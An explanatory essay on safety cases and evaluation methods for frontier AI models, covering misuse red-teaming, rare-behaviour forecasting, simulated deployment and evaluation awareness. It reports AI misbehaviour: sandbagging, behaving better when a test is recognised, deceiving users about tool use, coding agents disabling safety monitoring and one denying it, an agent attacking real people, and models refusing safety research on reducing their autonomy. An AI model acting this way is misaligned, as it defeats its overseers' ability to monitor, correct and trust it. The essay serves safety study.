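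To set the threshold, testers need to know how well people at each skill level would do without the model. Goemans and colleagues prefer to measure this by experiment, but study volunteers may be less determined than criminals and work under different constraints. The alternative is to ask experts to guess. Testers may also have a commercial incentive to pick tasks the model does badly, so Goemans and colleagues recommend having outsiders check the selection.

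Comparing skill can also miss the effect of repeated attempts. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the exercises and non-experts using the model solve 30%, which is below the threshold. If each attack on a real target also had a 30% chance of success, independently of the others, a non-expert who attacked ten targets would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that makes attacks easier to repeat could therefore increase harm without making anyone as skilled as an apprentice. Goemans and colleagues leave larger and more frequent attacks to further research. Until there is a better method, developers could at least set the threshold according to how many attempts an attacker could make.

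### Did the testers see the model's full ability?

Testers can often raise a model's score with better prompts, tools such as a web browser, "scaffolding" (software that helps the model plan and act in steps), or further training on the task. For threat models with sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep trying these methods until further effort brings little improvement, and to follow public leaderboards in case someone else has found a better technique. Even then, testers may underestimate what a state with secret training data could get the model to do.

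Clymer and colleagues thought the best way to bring out a model's hidden ability was to train it on examples of people performing the task. If the model still fails after this training, it probably can't do the task by the methods in the examples, though it might succeed by a method that nobody demonstrated.

Attackers will also have better scaffolding next year than testers have today, so the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of expected improvements. The developer has to write a new case once the real improvements exceed that margin. Suppose the threshold is 40%, the model scores 34% after the testers' best efforts, and better techniques typically add ten percentage points a year. The model is below the threshold today, but the margin raises its score to 44%, so the developer can't use the inability argument for a release that will last a year.

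A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought sandbagging was very unlikely in the models of the time. They proposed further training as a check, because deliberate failure would be hard to keep up while training rewards success. The problem is more pressing if a model can recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

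### When the argument rests on safeguards

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer needs a different argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The assistant's safeguards include training to refuse harmful requests, filters on user messages and the assistant's answers, and account bans.

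Experts first write a set of harmful requests. A red team, whose members are paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain answers to them. The developer records how long this takes and uses the times to estimate the expected damage per year:

R = a·D·∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts per year and *D* the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(t) is the probability of success after time *t*. The safeguards don't change what an attacker can eventually achieve in this model, but they delay it. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs an extra time *E*(r) to get *r* of them past the safeguards, then

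p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker needs answers to 60 requests and makes two a day, which takes 30 days. If the safeguards add half a day per request, the attacker needs 60 days. If 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 10% for 60, the safeguards reduce the number who get all 60 answers by three quarters.

The result depends heavily on the sample of requests. Suppose attackers could get the same information through innocent-looking questions that take only a twentieth of a day each. The safeguards would then add three days instead of 30, and hardly anyone would give up. In the example safety case, the only evidence that the requests are representative is expert assessment, and the only evidence that the assistant can't substantially raise the risk by other routes is expert assessment of test results. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that representative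 requests are hard to write when there are many routes to harm. They suggest choosing requests that are especially easy to get answered, because a red team that fails on these would probably fail on the others too.

The developer also needs a good sample of attackers. In the example, the red team's members must be more competent on average than individual novices, have at least the same resources, and earn more for succeeding. That makes it a strict test of the safeguards against a typical attacker. But users outnumber testers, and one user who finds a general way around the safeguards can share it with everyone. If 20 testers and 10,000 equally skilled users all look for such a method, there is a 0.2% chance that the best one comes from a tester.

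Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer continue testing after release, pay for reports of new methods, and fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after the safeguards failed completely, so responding within a month was fast enough. They accept that this wouldn't work for a harm that takes only a few requests or a few days.

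### How sure a developer can be

These arguments combine many claims, and small doubts about each one add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of the cyber template with seven components. To be 95% sure of the fragment's conclusion, a developer would have to be about 99.3% sure of each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A case with 30 such components would require 99.8% confidence in each.

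Barrett and colleagues consider such figures very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future. Experts who find a list of threat models adequate can hardly claim that there is less than a 1% chance they missed something important.

The calculation assumes that the conclusion needs every component and that the doubts are independent. Two separate arguments for the same conclusion could raise confidence in it. If each has an independent 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. But an inability argument and a safeguard argument that use the same list of threat models aren't independent, because a threat missing from the list undermines both.

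To make the probabilities less subjective, Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting and combining expert estimates. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but the estimates can still be wrong. Language models trained on similar text could easily overlook the same threat, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

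Barrett and colleagues also recommend that people outside the company search for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history is a weak reason not to try risk cases for frontier AI. Someone whose job is to show that a model is dangerous has a much stronger incentive to find a missing threat model than someone who hopes to release it.

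Even a sound argument about a model may not settle whether a product that uses it is safe. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, recommend a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument about the whole system. If a model makes a serious mistake in one medical summary in 1,000, the risk depends on whether a doctor checks the summary against the record or software acts on it automatically. The model's developer can't know this for every hospital, so each hospital needs its own safety case.

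### What the EU asks for and what companies promise

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice for these duties. Their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the code as voluntary and as one way to comply. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

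Companies that sign the Code accept in its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The chapter covers models but not the AI systems built with them, so it doesn't require the hospital's safety case.

Developers who follow the Code describe "systemic risk scenarios", which serve much the same purpose as threat models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template with sample wording for these scenarios and their accompanying tests and safeguards. According to the template, the Code doesn't prescribe this wording, which leaves companies considerable freedom in choosing their scenarios. An outline from METR (2025) also includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. This helps because testers who only work through a company's scenarios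 are unlikely to discover a threat the company left out.

Many companies describe how they choose threats in a safety framework, a policy for managing catastrophic risks across all their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100%, if the framework meets it to the highest standard.

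| What the graders assessed | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The whole framework | 8–34% | 18% |
| Risk identification as a whole | 7–32% | 16% |
| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk | 0–10% | Near 0% |
| Models of how risks lead to harm | 4–41% | Not given |

OpenAI scored highest on risk identification. Meta scored highest on modelling how risks lead to harm, with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios, such as an AI that breaks into a well-protected company network without human help, and lists the abilities each one would require, so outsiders can check whether Meta's tests match the threats it describes. They can't check whether companies are testing the most important scenarios, because no company publishes probabilities or severity scores for them.

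Nine of the 12 companies monitor between two and four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, and most companies don't explain why they chose those areas. Cohere says it excludes the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves because it considers the research on their likelihood too immature. But immature research is a poor reason to assume that a risk is small. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, and both require the risk to be measurable. This is practical for a testing programme, but it excludes threats that nobody has yet invented a test for.

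The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since Stelling and colleagues compare a young field with industries that have had decades to develop their methods. They graded only written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its framework promises. They also left out documents about individual models, where a company might explain its choice of threats in more detail. Anthropic, which had the highest overall score, replaced the graded version of its framework in February 2026.

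Immaturity is only part of the explanation. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 47% on risk identification, about three times the median. Copying competitors would hardly help with unknown risks, where the best score was 10%. Looking for unknown risks is the part of risk identification most relevant to completeness, and ISO 21448 already requires carmakers to look for unknown hazards.

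### How much transfers from driving

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the engineering behind it. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the danger at every stage of design, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. They want AI developers to adopt systematic hazard analysis and hazard logs, which record each known hazard and the developer's response. They also want industry standards like ISO 26262, which carmakers use to match the rigour of their safety work to the risk. Companies' own capability levels, which trigger stricter safeguards, could be a starting point.

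Evidence from development could especially help with the completeness problem. Removing dangerous material from the training data may weaken the model for every threat that depends on that material, including threats nobody listed, whereas a test result covers only the tasks in the test. But Clymer and colleagues consider it an open question how well such filtering works, because much dangerous knowledge also has harmless uses.

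Goemans and colleagues are more cautious about borrowing from other industries. They based parts of their template on safety cases for autonomous vehicles, but found that the wider literature provides only a basic method and doesn't necessarily suit frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues agree that many quantitative methods may not work well. For example, they doubt that mathematical proofs of software behaviour are feasible for large neural networks, since such proofs are already difficult for much simpler programs.

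A more basic problem with applying the driving calculations to misuse is that they treat exposure as independent of the vehicle's weaknesses. Low sun doesn't become more common because a taxi handles it badly, but attackers look for weaknesses and return to the ones that work. If one harmful request in a million gets past a model's safeguards because of an unusual phrasing, random sampling would suggest a tiny risk. Once somebody publishes the phrasing, most attackers may use it, and the earlier sample is no longer useful for estimating how often the safeguards fail.

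The methods from driving transfer better to accidents than to deliberate harm. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise records can sort the records into classes, measure how often each class occurs, estimate the share of records that belong to classes it hasn't seen, and test the model more heavily on the rare classes. It would still have to repeat the tests when the developer updates the model, as a self-driving taxi company does when its software changes.

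## Measured evidence on rare behaviour in frontier AI models

Proxy tasks measure whether a model can do something harmful. A developer also needs to know how often the model will do it in use, and no test comes close to the scale of real use. Deployed language models handle billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). If a model shows some behaviour once in ten million queries, a test of 10,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing it, but a billion queries will contain about 100 cases. Ruling out that rate with the zero-failure bound would take 30 million queries without a failure, and somebody would have to check every answer.

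### Forecasting the worst queries

Testers normally record one answer to each query and mark it as harmful or harmless. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer. A model might refuse one request every time and comply with another once in 10,000 attempts. Both requests would probably pass an ordinary test, although only the second is a risk.

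Testers can estimate this probability by asking the same question many times, which is slow. There is also a shortcut. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying these along a particular harmful answer gives the probability of that answer. This takes a single run, even if the answer is one in a million. The forecast then works as follows:

1. The testers draw a sample of queries and measure each one's elicitation probability *p*.
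2. They convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with *p*.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. They extend the line to the point where *S* is 1/*n*. The score there, converted back into a probability, is the forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which is a straight line on this scale.

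Suppose, with invented figures, that a test has 1,000 queries. The tenth-worst query produces a harmful answer once in 10^6 tries, and the worst does so once in 10^4. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Query | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| Worst in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
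| Worst in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| Worst in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Asking each of the 1,000 queries once would have had at most a 0.2% chance of producing any harmful answer, so an ordinary test would almost certainly have found none. The forecast shows that the risk is growing quickly.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, they report that 72% were within a factor of ten and that the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must miss by a factor of at least 3,000 on average,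 which would be hard to allow for in a safety case.

The method's errors tend to be on the safe side. It underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The bell curve mostly describes ordinary queries, much as a settled distribution of cut-ins mostly describes ordinary gaps.

The researchers also forecast misaligned choices when no one is attacking the model. They gave Claude 100,000 sets of instructions for jobs such as sales or medical assistance, then asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where the bad choice was never the more likely one in the test. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does during real work.

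The experiments extrapolated by at most three powers of ten, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues think the method could work at that range, since a billion is only a little further along a logarithmic scale, but nobody has the data to check.

### When the line doesn't hold

All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in deployment. Attackers break this assumption by changing their queries when they see what works. Customers can also break it, without malice, by giving a more capable model new kinds of work. Jones and colleagues mention both possibilities but did not test them.

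The forecast can be wrong even when the test queries come from the right distribution. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains an odd phrase that always triggers the behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, and the ten highest scores would then all come from queries without the phrase. The line would still give 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 queries, although there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is certain to trigger the behaviour. The method can forecast the worst result for the kinds of query in the sample but can't detect kinds that are absent from it, so a safety case that uses it also needs an estimate of how often those other kinds occur.

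### Tests drawn from real conversations

The most direct way to match the distribution of real use is to draw test cases from it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, the same grader counted them in real traffic, so the test's forecasts could be proved wrong, which is true of few safety tests.

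One study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before were right in only 7 of the 13, about as good as chance. This is a good argument for using random samples rather than collections of hard cases if the aim is to predict frequencies.

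The simulation did less well against a simple baseline, which forecasts that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, so it is mainly useful for predicting changes.

Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. When they compared old and new conversations within the same simulated environment, the largest error was about 2.5-fold. The choice of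 conversations was therefore a smaller problem than the realism of the simulated environment, at least for releases a few months apart.

The sample left out business customers, software that connects to the model directly, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Someone planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat. The simulation also regenerates only one reply, so it can't show problems that develop as a user and a new model respond to each other across 20 messages.

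The sample is still small for measuring rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues concede that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). Before the release of GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about three in 100,000 replies, and they found none. This result is useful, but a new kind of misbehaviour could stay within that limit and still occur about 30,000 times in a billion replies.

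One suggestion is to oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards, a method known as importance sampling. OpenAI's LASER tool uses a simple statistical classifier and a reasoning model to pick out conversations worth examining. A sample picked this way is good for finding failures, but the developer can use it to estimate a failure rate only if they know how likely each conversation was to be picked.

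Outsiders can't see a company's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. This is surprisingly good, given that people used chatbots rather differently in 2023. An independent assessor could use public conversations to check a developer's claims about common misbehaviour, though probably not about coding agents, which hardly existed when people wrote those messages.

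### Scenarios written by other models

Developers can't draw tests from real use for situations that haven't arisen yet, such as an AI system having the chance to sabotage safety research, so they increasingly have one model write and act out these scenarios for another. In Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, an "evaluator" model plays the users and invents the results of the tools that the "target" model calls. A person supplies a short starting description of each scenario, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new descriptions. Petri is meant for exploration and can find behaviour that nobody was looking for.

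*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that tests models for a behaviour the researcher names. The tool generates many scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. The paper reports results for four behaviours in 16 models. The tool's scores agreed closely with the team's own hand labels and separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

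Bloom measures how often a behaviour occurs in generated scenarios. If a model misbehaves in 20% of them, and such situations make up one in a million real conversations, users will see the behaviour once in five million conversations. Bloom has no data on how often these situations arise in real use, so its results are better for comparing models than for estimating harm. It also finds only behaviours that someone has specified in advance.

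*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is the most detailed published example of such testing. It tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. Each scenario combined four choices: the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the research would change the model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. Engineers build logical scenarios for driving in much the same way, and both methods have the weakness that they never vary a factor the designers didn't think of.

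Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they draw only a modest conclusion from this, because a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody would catch it. Two of the models did often refuse to help, for example with research meant to reduce models' autonomy.

Petri's evaluator can also rewind a conversation and try a different approach if the target refuses or says it is being tested. Rewinding helps to find behaviour but distorts any count of it. If a model does something in 5% of attempts and the evaluator makes ten attempts per scenario, the behaviour will appear at least once in about 40% of scenarios. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate results for the last attempt, any attempt and the average over attempts, and other users of such tools should do the same.

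### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a failure of realism, like the metal platform under the dummy pedestrian, but it is more serious because a model could in principle behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a large test can reveal as little as a much smaller one. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 conversations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it took all 10,000 conversations in a test to be real, we would expect about ten cases of misbehaviour. If it recognised 99% of them as tests, only the other 100 could reveal any, and there would be about a 90% chance that none did.

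Models can recognise many tests when someone asks them to. In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models which were tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. Li and colleagues used a similar procedure on newer tests and models, choosing the best questions for each model, and the 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best.

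About 11% of the variation in the models' judgements of how lifelike conversations were depended on which model had written the real ones, since all the judges rated Claude's conversations as more lifelike than GPT's or Gemini's. A study that compares one company's tests with another company's traffic may therefore partly be measuring writing style.

Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's data to compare tests with real use. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those in every traditional test set as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions. Without being asked, GPT-5.2 also reasoned that it was in an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

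Making the test environment more realistic makes tests harder to tell from real use, but only up to a point. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, a real coding assistant. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in this copy, the best model could tell the result from real use only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But every model they compared still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use, because of the task itself. This matters for dangerous tasks that hardly anyone gives a model today. It wouldn't matter if the same tasks were equally common in real use, as Souly and colleagues point out, because the model would be just as suspicious there.

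In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. This is the highest recent figure, and it comes from AISI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor models are weakening.

That figure means the possibility occurred to the model in nearly every run, which is a serious weakness in a test meant to show what the model does when it thinks nobody is checking. But the model may have considered the possibility without believing it. The 96% also comes from a single test, and without a matching figure from real use there is no way to tell how unusual the suspicion is. It also doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

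These rates can also fall. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for OpenAI, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. The lower rate could mean that the model was less suspicious or that it wrote less of its suspicion down. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares remarks about testing in safety tests and in deployment traffic, also notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

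### Does recognition change behaviour?

Evidence on how awareness of testing affects a model's behaviour is mixed, and the effect isn't always the one people fear. But *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo, 2025) reported that suppressing a model's awareness of testing increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. That model would look safer in tests than it is.

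Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI working as agents. When the models met a warning or restriction in the middle of a long task, they made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling them that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what it was testing made a large difference, improving the results when the stated purpose was correct and worsening them when it was wrong. Some failures in tests may therefore happen because a model guesses the purpose wrongly and solves the wrong problem.

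Results can also change between versions of a model. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described taking a task that tempts models to cheat and adding one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one rather obvious trap, so the difference between the two versions matters more than the exact numbers. A developer who showed last year that awareness of being tested had no effect would need to repeat the test on a new version.

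Other studies find small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which models' spoken awareness of being tested had little influence on their behaviour, and another in which compliance rates differed by more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models. These results needn't conflict, because researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean recognising a test when asked, mentioning it unprompted or acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which of these was measured.

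A safety case should therefore report how much evaluation awareness changes the results, as well as how often it occurs. In its report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that internal signs of awareness were linked to something the model chose to do in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the report offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse. The objection is fair, because readers can't correct the measured rate of misbehaviour using only the percentage of aware transcripts. If they knew that awareness halved the rate, they could double the measured figure to compensate.

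### Incidents as a check on the tests

Incidents during deployment show what the tests left out. In *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (October 2026), Zorz reported that OpenAI's agents had disabled safety monitoring during routine coding tasks and that one of them denied it, but nobody had yet explained why.

The simulation based on ChatGPT conversations couldn't have contained these events, because it excluded coding agents. Williams and colleagues also ran a simulation with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, which is much closer to the setting of these events. Another model simulated the computer systems that the agent tried to use. This model had the original session, a copy of the code and other aids, and its results were so realistic that a judge model picked the real session only about half the time. Such a simulation could include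 an agent that switches off its monitoring, if the simulated systems include the monitoring and let the agent change it. But if an agent did this once in a million sessions, 120,000 sessions would have only an 11% chance of showing it.

Testers can generate a scenario instead of waiting for a rare event to occur. Bloom could have measured this behaviour if somebody had named it in advance, and AISI's scenarios already included work on choosing monitors for other models. But a scenario about monitoring draws attention to monitoring, whereas OpenAI's agents were doing routine work. That routine work was an important part of the scenario, and a tester who thinks of sabotage as dramatic could easily leave it out.

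Task length also affects the risk of rare harmful behaviour. OpenAI paused the internal use of a new long-running model after a series of incidents, and concluded that it had to judge where a whole sequence of actions was heading as well as whether each action was allowed. An agent with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful step at each action has a 0.5% chance of taking one in a task of 500 actions. A test of single actions would measure only the smaller figure, and would miss the harm entirely if it came from a combination of steps that were each permissible.

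OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the incidents and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use. Most tests lack this kind of evidence. Because the new tests describe failures that have already happened, they may not catch other kinds. OpenAI could check this by writing tests from half of its incidents and seeing whether they catch a model that fails in the ways seen in the other half. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring, deployment simulation and auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour, which makes sense because these methods choose their cases so differently.

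A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as an incident during AISI's own security testing shows. Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In later simulated repeats, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

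Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model believes it is in a simulation and might act differently if the stakes were real. Figures from ordinary use support this advice. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, which would be 54 million in every billion. A model that is careless whenever it thinks nothing is real could therefore be careless in many real conversations.
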